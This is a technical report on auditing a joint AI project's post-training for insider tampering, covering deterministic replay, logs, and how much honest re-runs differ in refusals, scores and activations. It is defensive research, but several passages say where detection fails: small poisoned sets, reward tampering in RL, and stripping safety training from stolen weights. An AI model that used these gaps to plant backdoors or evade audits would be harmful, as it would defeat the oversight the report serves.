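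The method worked on a real run. The experimenters trained a 7B model for 100 steps and planted a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The auditor drew ten steps, accepted the first seven, and stopped at step 35, where the recorded update size was zero but the recomputed value was about 0.085. Separate checks aimed at steps 19 and 51 caught the other two. In further tests with models of 7B to 14B, all 2,100 replayed steps were bit for bit identical.

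Determinism made the 7B training 13% to 50% slower, with longer texts slowed the most. Keeping the records added less than 1%. This is affordable for SFT and DPO. The 32B Olmo 3 Instruct model needed 1,422 GPU-hours for its own SFT and DPO, so a 50% slowdown would add about 700 GPU-hours to each run, or roughly $1,000 to $2,100. Storage would grow more, because ordinary post-training changes all the weights. At four bytes per number, a complete checkpoint of a 32B model takes about 384 gigabytes for the weights and the optimizer's two running averages.

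If the final weights don't match, a second party that replays the whole run can quickly find where the two runs diverged. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) uses a binary search. The two sides compare hashes of a checkpoint halfway through the run. If the hashes match, the runs diverged later, and if they don't, the runs diverged earlier. Ten comparisons are enough to find the first difference among a thousand checkpoints. A third party then has to recompute only one short stretch to see who is right.

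The replay in *ReplayAudit* needs the same type of chip as the original run. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction for the pretraining of a 1.6B model by fixing the order of every calculation, so anyone can repeat any single step exactly on an Nvidia chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor.

The most important limit, which Proof-of-Training-Steps shares, is that an audit would pass harmful data that the parties openly committed to. *ReplayAudit* explicitly excludes such data from its scope.

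### Why reinforcement learning is harder to replay

In SFT and DPO, the training examples normally exist before the run starts, and the seed fixes their order. In RL, the model generates its own training material during the run. A tiny numerical difference can change one word in an answer, which changes the rest of the answer, its score and the next weight update. The updated model then generates different answers to later prompts.

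The differences come from rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent and rounds to −65,504, so adding 65,504 then gives 0.

A fixed seed does not prevent this when the model generates answers. The program that runs the model processes many requests together in a batch, and how it groups its additions depends partly on how busy it is. An answer can therefore depend on which other requests share the batch. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a 30B model 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, with random sampling switched off. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33.

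The remedy is to make the calculation batch-invariant, so that a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a way to do this in September 2025. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), 1,000 repeated runs of an 8B model gave identical output with this method, but the first implementation reduced speed by about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) extended the work to SGLang, a popular program for running models, and to slime, a framework for RL. Slime's *Reproducibility* documentation page lists the few settings needed to reproduce an RL experiment bit for bit, with a 0.5B model as its example.

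The slowdown has since shrunk a lot. Xin and colleagues keep the fast methods of calculation and fix in advance the few values that would otherwise depend on the batch. They tested 512 answers on each of three models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, using random sampling from fixed seeds. Every answer stayed the same when they changed the batches. Their system generated 8% to 16% fewer tokens per second than the standard one.

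Developers have their own reasons to want deterministic calculation, which makes a joint project more likely to adopt it. In RL, the program that generates the answers and the one that computes the updates can calculate different probabilities for the same words. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents a way to make these probabilities identical, even when the two programs divide the model among different numbers of chips. In a test by Xin and colleagues on a 1.5B model, ordinary training collapsed, with the average reward falling from 0.73 to 0.44, while training with identical probabilities stayed stable and reached 0.84. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on one of the largest open models, describes using deterministic and batch-invariant calculation throughout pretraining, post-training and use, mainly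 to make faults easier to trace.

Large RL runs are also asynchronous, which makes them harder to replay even when every calculation is exact. Some answers take far longer than others, and waiting for the slowest would leave expensive chips idle. As *DORA* (2026) explains, asynchronous systems let one training batch mix answers from several versions of the model, usually with a limit $K$ on how many versions old an answer may be:

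$$v(\theta) - v(w_i) \le K$$

Here $v(\theta)$ is the number of the version now in training, and $v(w_i)$ is the number of the version that wrote answer $i$. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system in which a single long answer can begin under one version and continue under later ones. Its tokens are on average five versions behind, and the system discards answers that miss their deadline. The training data therefore depend on how fast each machine ran that day, which no seed can reproduce.

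A log of the first run can supply the answers for the second. The Beam system already records which version of the model produced each token. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a log that stores every token as soon as the model generates it, so that work can resume after a machine fails. If the project also records which answers went into each batch and what scores they received, a second party can treat the answers as fixed data and replay only the updates, much as in SFT. For the 32B Olmo 3 Think model, not having to generate the answers would save about 71% of the GPU-hours spent on RL.

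However, that would only prove that the updates followed from the log. An insider could have put answers in the log that the model never wrote, and these would work like poisoned SFT data. With batch-invariant calculation and known seeds, the second party could check for this by feeding each logged answer through the right version of the model and seeing whether that version would have picked every token. This is much faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Xin and colleagues recomputed the probabilities of their 512 answers this way and got identical results. Nobody has reported doing it for a run in which the model version changes halfway through an answer.

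Tools add another source of variation. A model learning to write software runs commands, and the results may depend on the clock, the network or the version of some package. DeepSeek's system keeps an ordered log of every command and its result for each sandbox (an isolated computer in which the model works), and can reproduce any past session from it. But a second party that replays the log is trusting the recorded results. If the insider changed a test so that insecure code passed, the log will contain the false pass. The second party should therefore rerun a random sample of the commands in its own sandboxes, and accept some innocent differences. If a model scores the answers, the second party also needs that model, in the version used at each point in training. In DeepSeek-V4 the judge is the model being trained, so the judge changes throughout training.

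As of late 2026, the components for replaying RL exist, but the published demonstrations are much simpler than a frontier training run. The exact matches in *Detent* hold only for the same model on the same arrangement of machines with the same settings, and its developers have deferred RL in which the model uses tools. A joint project that wants exact replay has to decide before training starts, because nobody can reconstruct a missing log afterwards. If it doesn't, the closest copy it can make is a re-run with the same recipe.

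If the second party can choose how closely to copy the first run, it should start by replaying SFT and DPO exactly, because this takes little compute and doesn't require guessing the trigger. It should then re-run at least the SFT and safety training with its own recipe, to look for poison in the declared data. For RL, it can replay the updates from the log and check the logged answers. If the project's engineers are under suspicion, it is worth also re-running the same recipe on different software, because they could have altered the shared training code.

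### The security price

Each additional site that holds the base weights and the recipe gives thieves another place to steal them from. If each of $n$ sites has an independent chance $p$ of having the weights stolen each year, the yearly chance of at least one theft is $1 - (1-p)^n$. With an invented figure of 2% per site, this rises from 2% for one site to almost 10% for five. Real sites are not equally secure, and a thief would choose the weakest, so adding one careless site could raise the risk more than adding several careful ones.

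The theft is worse because post-training is cheap. A base model has had no safety training, and a thief who also has the recipe can leave out the safety examples and repeat the rest. For the 32B Olmo 3 Instruct, the thief would get a capable model without refusals for roughly the $11,000 to $21,000 that the honest second party pays for its check.

A closer copy exposes more material to theft. An own-recipe re-run exposes only the base model and a specification that the project might publish anyway. A same-recipe re-run also exposes the data, code and scoring methods, which may have cost far more to develop than the final run. An exact replay adds intermediate checkpoints and complete logs. In a joint project where every member already holds the base model, the extra exposure is mainly the recipe. The recipe is still valuable to rivals, and an insider in a second country could study it to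 design tampering that the comparison would miss.

The second party could send its own staff and software to the project's data centre and do the re-run there, so no new copy leaves the building. But it would then have to trust the machines there, which may be what it doubts. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let it check training without seeing the weights or data, but they are slow. *ReplayAudit* cites a 2026 system for LoRA fine-tuning that needs two to four minutes to prove a single training step.

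A state that only wants the option to check later can ask for much less. Giving each member the sealed hash when training ends reveals nothing that would help a thief, and it stops the project from rewriting its records before an audit.

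## How alike honest re-runs behave

Unless the second party replays the whole run exactly, it needs to know how much honest models usually differ. This depends on what it measures and on whether it repeats the official recipe or writes its own.

### Two post-trainings of one base model

The most detailed evidence comes from the 150 small models that Chang and colleagues compared in October 2026. They wanted to know whether a model's weaknesses come from its pretraining data or from the particular pretraining run, but 75 pairs of their models also differ exactly as an official model and an honest re-run would.

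They took 75 base models of 1 billion parameters from DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs on each of 25 data sets. They post-trained every base model twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each post-training run consisted of SFT on about 866,000 examples, including 110,800 safety examples, and then DPO on about 378,000 pairs. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours, compared with about 745 for one pretraining run.

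They then gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts and sampled 20 answers to each. They used WildGuard, a model trained to recognise refusals, to identify which answers were refusals. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 answers that were not refusals, so each model has 3,212 failure rates. Two models are alike in this sense if they have high failure rates on the same prompts.

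An ordinary correlation between two such lists understates how alike the models are, because 20 answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. Even a model compared with itself would score below 1. Chang and colleagues therefore corrected for the noise:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a \, \rho_b}}$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary correlation, and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two lists. A list's reliability is how well it would correlate with a second list made from 20 fresh answers by the same model. It is estimated as $\rho = 2h/(1+h)$, where $h$ is the correlation between two halves of the 20 answers. For two post-trainings of one base model, $r$ was typically 0.930 and the reliabilities were about 0.945, so the corrected value is about 0.984, and most of the apparent disagreement came from the small number of answers.

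The table gives the averages over all 25 data sets.

| | Same base model, new post-training seed | Same pretraining data, new pretraining run | Different pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Prompts that work at least 9 times in 10 on one model and also do so on the other | 75% | 61% | 59% |
| Prompts that work at least 9 times in 10 on one model and at most 1 time in 10 on the other | 1 in 240,825 | about 1 in 480 | about 1 in 260 |

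The correlations came in this order for all 25 data sets. In smaller models, two post-trainings of the same base correlated at 0.988 with 150 million parameters and 0.981 with 300 million, so there is no sign of a trend with size in this narrow range.

The last row may be the most useful to a second party. Honest re-runs often differed on prompts near a threshold, but there was almost never a prompt that one model nearly always refused and the other nearly always complied with. If tampering reversed ten of the 3,212 prompts in this way, the correlation would fall by only about 0.01, which is within the variation between honest pairs, but ten such reversals would be extraordinary for an honest pair. The second party should therefore check individual prompts as well as the overall correlation.

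### Where honest models still differ

A correlation also ignores any uniform shift. If one model failed 10 percentage points more often than another on every prompt, the two lists would still correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore looked separately at each model's average failure rate. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%, though the last figure could plausibly range from 11% to 37%.

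The average failure rate varied across post-training seeds with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The difference between two honest runs would then have a standard deviation of about 3 points ($2.1 \times \sqrt{2}$), and roughly one pair in twenty would differ by more than 6 points. A second party that found the official model 4 points easier to jailbreak than its own would have no reason to suspect tampering.

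The most effective attack can also change. Of the prompts, 1,212 wrapped a harmful request in one of 91 fixed attack templates. The template that worked best on one model also worked best on its re-run in only 67% of pairs. This fell to 27% with a new pretraining run. But the changes mostly involved templates that worked almost equally well. A re-run reversed the order of two templates 2.2% of the time when one led the other by 10 to 20 points, and 0.05% of the time when the lead was above 20 points.

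The absolute failure rates are less trustworthy than the comparisons. WildGuard classified 55% of a sample of answers as failures to refuse, while two of the researchers, labelling the same answers by hand, counted 30%. WildGuard's mistakes could also exaggerate the similarity, because two models post-trained from one base often give nearly the same answer and WildGuard may misclassify both. The researchers checked this on four models by hand-labelling three answers to each of 100 prompts. Without correction for noise, pairs from one base correlated at 0.635 and pairs from different pretraining runs at 0.479. The gap is therefore real, but the 0.984 figure depends on WildGuard.

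### A second team repeats a published run

Before relying on their results, Chang and colleagues checked that they could reproduce the post-training of OLMo 2 1B, a model the Allen Institute had already released. This check, which began with a false alarm, is the closest published case to what a second state would do.

One team downloaded the base model named on the Allen Institute's model card, followed the published recipe and used the same seed. On all seven collections of test prompts, their model's refusal rate was within 3 points of the official model's. But prompt by prompt, the two models correlated at only 0.811 (without noise correction), while two of the team's own runs with different seeds correlated at 0.933. By comparing the weights, the team found that the institute had started from a different checkpoint than the one on the model card, though from the same repository.

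If the two parties had been states, a mismatch like this could easily have led to an accusation. The mismatch did not show up in the average refusal rates, so a second party that compared only averages would have accepted a model built on a different base.

When the team started from the right checkpoint, its model matched the institute's official model much more closely. After SFT, the two models had a noise-corrected correlation of 0.997, and their refusal rates differed by at most 0.8 points on any collection. After DPO, the correlation was 0.990, but the team's model refused 5.2 points less often on one collection, WildJailbreak. Another honest run, with a different seed, refused 10.8 points less often than the official model on that collection.

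The team then ran DPO again, starting from the institute's own SFT model. The gap shrank to at most 1.0 point on every collection. Most of the 5.2 points had come from the tiny difference between the two SFT models, which DPO amplified. So if the project shares its intermediate checkpoints, a second party can repeat SFT, compare the result with the official SFT checkpoint, and then start DPO from that official checkpoint. Each comparison will be more sensitive than one made only at the end.

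Reusing the official seed also makes honest re-runs more alike. On the main pretraining data set, the researchers post-trained twelve models again with the same seeds, changing only how the SFT work was divided among the chips. The calculations were not identical bit for bit, but the corrected correlation averaged 0.9999, and no refusal rate moved by more than 2.3 points. Reusing the seed made much less difference in pretraining, where repeats correlated at 0.844 with the same seed and 0.814 with different seeds. A second party should therefore start with the official seed, which gives the sharpest comparison, and then use new seeds to learn how much honest runs vary.

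It isn't clear how far these figures apply to a frontier model, because the largest models in the study had 1 billion parameters and their post-training included no RL. In some other methods, the seed also controls more than the order of the examples. With LoRA, for example, it can set the starting values of the added matrices. Honest runs would probably vary more when more of the training is random.

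### Other measures after SFT and DPO

Refusals can vary more when later training contains no safety data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model on two general instruction data sets with the safety questions removed. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning made every model less safe, but by different amounts. The largest gap between seeds was for Llama, where one seed's model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another's fulfilled 82%.

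Some of that gap is sampling error, since the test used randomly sampled answers to 440 requests, which gives a standard error of up to about 2 points for each model. The experiment also differed from a full post-training run because it used LoRA on a compressed version of the model. Still, many recipes teach safety early and then train on other subjects, and the second party should be ready for a wider spread with those recipes than the 2.1 points above.

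The error bars that developers usually publish reflect only the limited number of test questions or answers, not how much the model changes from one training run to the next. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a fine-tuning project that repeated its recipe with new seeds to find its "noise floor". The variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance. Until then, the project had been reporting differences between recipes that were too small to distinguish from noise.

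For mathematics, the spread depends heavily on the training method. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models from the Qwen 2.5 family with several methods and tested them on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school word problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, three SFT runs scored between 53.9% and 55.2%, and three DPO runs scored between 48.2% and 49.6%. Three runs with KTO, a related method that uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs, varied more, from 48.9% to 53.2%. A second party therefore can't assume that the spread measured for one method holds for another.

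Larger models weren't always steadier. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. These scores were low more because of format than arithmetic. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% when answers had to follow the expected layout and 62.9% when the right number was accepted anywhere. A difference between an official model and a re-run could also come from how each writes its answers, so marking them both strictly and leniently is useful.

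### An honest fault that looks like tampering

Li also found a fault in the training code. PyTorch, the training library, has a component that shuffles the examples and divides them among the chips. This component has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and the code did not set it to the run's seed. Runs with supposedly different seeds therefore trained on the examples in the same order. Three DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters all scored exactly 51.18%.

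After correcting the fault, Li trained three new models with each method. IPO and SimPO are variants of DPO.

| Method | Score with the fault (%) | Three scores after the correction (%) | Change in the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 53.9, 54.0, 55.2 | −0.3 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.0, 52.2, 52.5 | −0.2 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 48.9, 51.3, 53.2 | −0.6 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 48.2, 49.4, 49.6 | −2.1 |
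| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | −4.8 |

For DPO and SimPO, the old score was higher than all three new ones, and the change was larger than the spread between seeds. Suppose a joint project had made its official model with the faulty code and a second party repeated the training with working code. The second party would find a difference larger than the spread among its own three runs. The project would make matters worse by reporting, in good faith, that its runs never varied. Both sides would then have reason to suspect tampering, even though the cause was one missing setting.

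But the fault affected only the order of the examples, and that order was as legitimate as any other. The old scores should therefore fall within the range of honest runs, but three runs are too few to establish that range. A standard $t$-test, which accounts for estimating the spread from only three runs, gives a 13% chance of a difference as large as the one for DPO and a 20% chance for SimPO. In another set of five DPO runs of the same size, the average was 49.8% and the standard deviation was 2.27 points, so a score of 51.2% would have been unremarkable. A second party could avoid a false accusation by running more seeds and checking that changing the seed changes the order of the data.

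### After reinforcement learning

Average scores can vary as little across re-runs after RL as after SFT. The experiments below all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant, in which the model answers each problem several times and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Li's three RL runs of a 1.5B model scored 57.5%, 57.9% and 58.6% on GSM8K. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) averages scores over six mathematical tests and reports a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.46 points for a 1.5B model and 0.44 for a 7B model. These scores average many answers, which removes much of the noise.

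Other experiments found much larger differences. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports three runs of an agent that has to respond while information is still arriving, with standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points on three kinds of task. Part of this spread is probably due to the main test having only 200 tasks. The developers reported the average of the three seeds but based their released model on the best one, which scored near the top of the range on every kind of task. A joint project might well do the same. If it trains several models and releases the best, the official model will usually score higher than an honest re-run, so the second party needs to know how many candidates there were.

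Two runs can also reach similar scores after improving at different rates, so the result depends on when training stops. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), two runs of a 1B model ended at 47.0% and 50.3% after 200 steps. One peaked at step 150 and then declined, while the other reached its best score at the end.

An average score can hide differences in which problems a model solves only occasionally. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tested three runs of a 7B model on hard competition problems. The table gives the share of problems solved in a single attempt and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

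| Seed | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 43.3% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 47.8% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 44.4% |

The run with seed 42 was the worst with a single attempt and the best with 256 attempts. Some tampering would also show up only occasionally, and a second party that samples many answers to find it will encounter more innocent differences like this one.

The variation arises partly because a seed controls more in RL than in SFT. *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on training small models to find the right place to click on a screen, describes three runs that started from the same byte-identical checkpoint. The seed determined which 8,000 prompts were used, their order, and the random choices made when the model wrote its practice answers. A second party could remove one source of difference by keeping the selection of prompts fixed.

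All of these results concern scores on tasks with checkable answers. Chang and colleagues compared refusals prompt by prompt across several honest runs, but there seems to be no similar study of models that have been through RL. Some developers do part of their safety training in RL, so this is a serious gap for anyone checking a current model. A project could measure how much refusals vary for its own model by running a shortened RL stage a few times, though short runs may vary less than full ones.

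### When the second party uses its own recipe

Honest differences are far larger in an own-recipe re-run. Chang and colleagues provide the best measurement, from a test that changed only part of the recipe. They replaced the safety examples, which made up 13% of the SFT data, with the same number from other public collections. The replacements included as many refusals of harmful requests as the originals. The rest of the SFT data, the DPO stage and all the settings stayed the same.

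The refusal patterns of two models from the same base, one trained on each set of safety examples, correlated at only 0.558. Pretraining the whole model again gave a correlation of 0.811, so replacing an eighth of the SFT data changed the pattern more. The average failure rate also fell from 49% to 25%. For models pretrained on two other data sets, it fell from 52% to 36% and from 52% to 38%. The researchers had not tried to make the models safer or less safe, and had expected the rate to rise.

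The correlation between the models depended on the test prompts. It was 0.821 on 1,212 prompts from HarmBench, but only 0.390 on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak. The original safety data included WildJailbreak's own training examples and the replacement data did not, which probably explains the gap. If only one party has trained on a certain style of jailbreak, a test in that style mostly measures this difference in training. The parties would do better to use prompts written after both models were finished.

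Models trained on different safety data correlated at 0.558 when they shared a base model and at 0.470 when they came from different pretraining runs. The base therefore has some effect on behaviour that persists when the safety data changes, which could help an insider who can tamper with the base.

Similar scores don't guarantee similar behaviour either. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one 7B image-reading model on three different sets of 2,000 worked examples. The examples that used tools called them once in one set, two or three times in another, and at least four times in the third. All three models then went through the same RL, with the same questions in the same order, and ended with accuracies of 67.7%, 67.7% and 66.2%. But they used tools on 75%, 21% and 5% of the test questions. A second party comparing only the accuracies would conclude that the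 models were nearly the same, while one comparing tool use would find a large difference that tampering didn't cause.

The training method matters as well as the data. Li trained the same 1.5B model on GSM8K problems with five methods, and the resulting GSM8K scores differed by up to 19.3 points. The same models differed by only 0.54 points on a harder mathematics test and 0.47 on general reasoning. It may therefore be fair to compare broad ability even between models trained with quite different recipes, provided that neither was trained specially for the test. Such a comparison could help detect crude sabotage, but probably not a backdoor.

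Political opinions are much easier to move. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used survey questions on which most American Democrats give one answer and most Republicans another. They trained 7B and 8B base models on mixtures of the two sets of answers and calculated an agreement score:

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model agrees with the first and second group, so 0.5 means it agrees with both equally often. Liu and colleagues changed only the mixture in the SFT data and produced versions of one base model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99.

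When the models answered without reasoning first, they exaggerated the data's lean towards one party on the topics the data covered. After SFT, doing DPO and then RL exaggerated the lean least, while doing RL and then DPO exaggerated it strongly. Another round of SFT on balanced data could remove an existing lean, but DPO on the same data barely changed it.

Two member states that both try to write even-handed training data could end up with models whose political leanings differ noticeably, for example because one collected slightly more examples from a certain group of newspapers or ran its post-training stages in a different order. A political difference between the official model and a re-run that used a state's own recipe is therefore weak evidence of tampering, unless the difference is large and consistently favours one party.

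### What to expect from a shared base and specification

Different teams have post-trained the same base model. Tülu 3 405B, for example, shares its base with Meta's own post-trained version of Llama 3.1 405B. But the two teams were not working towards the same written specification. There seems to be no published comparison of two independent models that were, so any figure for how alike such models behave is an extrapolation.

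A reasonable guess is that the pattern of successful jailbreaks would correlate at about 0.4 to 0.6 between honest re-runs, after correcting for noise. The 0.558 figure came from changing only the safety examples in SFT. A second party with its own recipe would also change the remaining SFT data, the DPO pairs and perhaps the methods, which should lower the correlation. A common specification should raise it, because both teams would be aiming at the same refusals. Agreement will probably be higher on plainly worded harmful requests, since even models from different pretraining runs correlated at 0.890 on those, compared with 0.811 on jailbreaks.

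The project could replace this guess with a measurement by asking two teams that nobody suspects of tampering to post-train a small base model to the project's specification. At the scale Chang and colleagues used, each run would take about 30 GPU-hours, so most of the work would be preparing the data.

The table lists the expected similarities. SD is the standard deviation between honest runs, and a dash means that none of the measurements above covers that combination. The last column gives results from changing only part of a recipe, except in the first row, where the entry is a guess.

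| Measure | Same recipe and seed | Same recipe, new seed | Own recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which jailbreaks work, after SFT and DPO | Correlation 0.99 to 1.00 | Correlation 0.98 | 0.56 with other safety data; perhaps 0.4 to 0.6 with everything changed |
| How often jailbreaks work, after SFT and DPO | Usually within 2 points, once 5 | SD 2 points overall; up to 11 points apart on one collection | 14 to 24 points apart |
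| Unsafe requests fulfilled, after fine-tuning without safety data | — | Up to 9 points apart | — |
| Mathematics, after SFT or DPO | Usually identical on one chip | SD 0.2 to 2.3 points at 1.5B | Up to 19 points apart on the trained task, about 0.5 on others |
| Accuracy, after RL | — | SD about 0.5 points in mathematics, 5 to 12 in a small test of agents | Within 2 points |
| Use of tools, after RL | — | — | From 5% to 75% of questions |
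| Agreement with one political party | — | — | From 0.00 to 0.99, depending on the opinions in the data |
| Refusals, after RL | — | — | — |

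## How alike honest re-runs are inside

A comparison of answers can miss a backdoor if nobody sends the trigger. The backdoor is still in the weights, and it may also affect how the model processes ordinary text. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that training on a narrow subject leaves traces in a model's activity even on random text. The traces were clear enough to reveal the subject, though mixing ordinary text into the training data largely removed them.

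A second party can therefore look inside the models too, provided it knows how much honest re-runs differ there.

### Weights, activations and features

To compare weights, the second party subtracts the base model from each finished model. This gives an update $\Delta = \theta - \theta_0$, which has a length and a direction. The cosine measures how far two updates point the same way:

$$\cos(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) = \frac{\Delta_A \cdot \Delta_B}{\|\Delta_A\| \, \|\Delta_B\|}$$

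A cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means that the updates are at right angles.

Activations are the numbers that a network's layers produce while it processes a text. To compare them, the second party feeds both models the same texts. A common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations at one layer, with a row for each text and the averages subtracted. Then

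$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^{\top} X\|^2}{\|X^{\top} X\| \, \|Y^{\top} Y\|}$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. As *Hyper-Representations* (2024) points out, it doesn't depend on how a network's units happen to be numbered.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one is usually involved in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features correspond to something recognisable, such as numerals. Both models' activations have to go through the same autoencoder, because two autoencoders trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features, according to a study that Chen and colleagues cite.

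Both weights and activations are worth examining, because an insider who hid a change from a test of one would not automatically have hidden it from a test of the other. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that either was enough to identify the objective of a fine-tuning run without error, although the two signals had almost nothing in common geometrically.

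### Features that are active together

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how much re-runs differ inside. For each model, they built a graph as follows:

1. They ran 500 short passages of general text through the model and recorded the activations at the last token, in layers 14 and 22.
2. They converted these into features, using autoencoders trained on the base model. Each has 32,768 features, of which 50 are active at a time.
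3. For each passage, they multiplied the strength of every active feature in layer 14 by that of every active feature in layer 22, and kept the 2,000 largest products.
4. They averaged the products over all passages and kept the 10,000 strongest links.

The distance between two graphs with link sets $E_A$ and $E_B$ is the share of links that only one of them has:

$$D = 1 - \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

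The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned to write commands for software tools. The table gives the distances between pairs of re-runs and between each re-run and the base model. The last column shows how many re-runs were farther from the base model than any two re-runs were from each other.

| Training | Two re-runs | Re-run and base | Outside the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with LoRA, 4 runs | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 4 of 4 |
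| SFT with LoRA, 20 runs | 0.030–0.039 | 0.057–0.064 | 20 of 20 |
| SFT of all weights | 0.095–0.126 | 0.308–0.319 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 12 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.034 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO with LoRA, 60 steps | 0.029–0.033 | 0.032–0.037 | 3 of 4 |
| RL of all weights | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT with LoRA | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |

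An SFT model differed from the base in about 306 of their 10,000 links, and from another SFT model in about 181. These figures imply that two SFT runs shared about 70% of their changes. The same calculation would give 50% if the base were no different from another re-run. One SFT model lay 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between re-runs, though four runs are too few to turn that into a strong probability. The result held on Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model from another company, with a different family of autoencoders.

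The spread between honest re-runs determines how large tampering must be for a second party to notice it. An official SFT model would look odd if it lay more than about 0.04 from the honest re-runs with LoRA, or about 0.13 when the project trains all the weights. This entire SFT, 900 examples over 29 steps, moved the graph by only about 0.06 with LoRA. A few hundred poisoned examples among hundreds of thousands of honest ones might well move it too little to notice. This is an extrapolation, because Chen and colleagues compared honest runs with their base and did not test a poisoned one.

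The DPO models were at the edge of their own range of variation, and five times as much training moved them only slightly further. The DPO runs used one-tenth the learning rate of the SFT runs, which may partly explain the difference between the two methods.

The RL result should worry a second party more. RL raised the model's accuracy on the tool-using task from 53% to about 89%, yet its graph was no farther from the base than two RL runs were from each other. The measurement can therefore fail to distinguish a large change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. This might be because the passages were general text rather than tool-using tasks. Chen and colleagues also tried prompts from the task itself, but the measurement was then too noisy to detect even the SFT. Similar graphs for an official RL model and a re-run are therefore weak evidence that nobody tampered with the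 reward.

Every SFT run also falls outside the spread on four other measures, including CKA. Depending on the measure, between zero and three of the four DPO runs at 29 steps fall outside, as does at most one of the five RL runs. The parties should agree on a measure beforehand so that nobody can choose whichever one supports an accusation.

CKA can also indicate whether the project used the training method it declared. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained one 4B model on the same mathematical answers with several methods. SFT and a variant that weights answers by their reward had a CKA above 0.99 at every layer. For DPO and an offline version of GRPO, CKA fell to about 0.45 in the later layers. If the second party repeats a declared DPO stage and gets a late-layer CKA of 0.45, it should ask whether the project really ran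 DPO. A CKA of 0.99 is much less informative, since an insider could give some examples more weight without lowering it noticeably.

The second party may not need a trained autoencoder to detect a difference. When Chen and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's features with random directions, SFT stood out just as clearly. But only a trained autoencoder can show what changed. Of the link weight that SFT removed but RL kept, 63% had led to a single feature, which responds to numerals, white space and markup. A list of such features might suggest prompts for an investigator to try.

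Even a clear difference in the graph doesn't prove that the model computes its answers differently. Chen and colleagues tested this by disabling or altering some of the affected features, with mixed results. They also note that the full procedure covers only one 1.7B model and one SFT recipe. The RL runs varied from 100 to 300 steps, and one had a different reward. These differences widen the spread among the RL runs and make a real change harder to detect. They therefore treat any result within the spread as a failure to detect a change, not as evidence that there was none.

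### Measuring on different chips

Chen and colleagues also found that changing the type of chip can move the graph, which matters a great deal to two countries with different chips. They built the base model's graph on an Nvidia L40S, then rebuilt it on an H200 from the same weights, texts and software. It moved by 0.037, about as much as a new seed moves it. Three other graphs moved by similar amounts when they switched from an L40S or A100 to an H200. When they rebuilt each graph on its original type of chip, it came out identical bit for bit.

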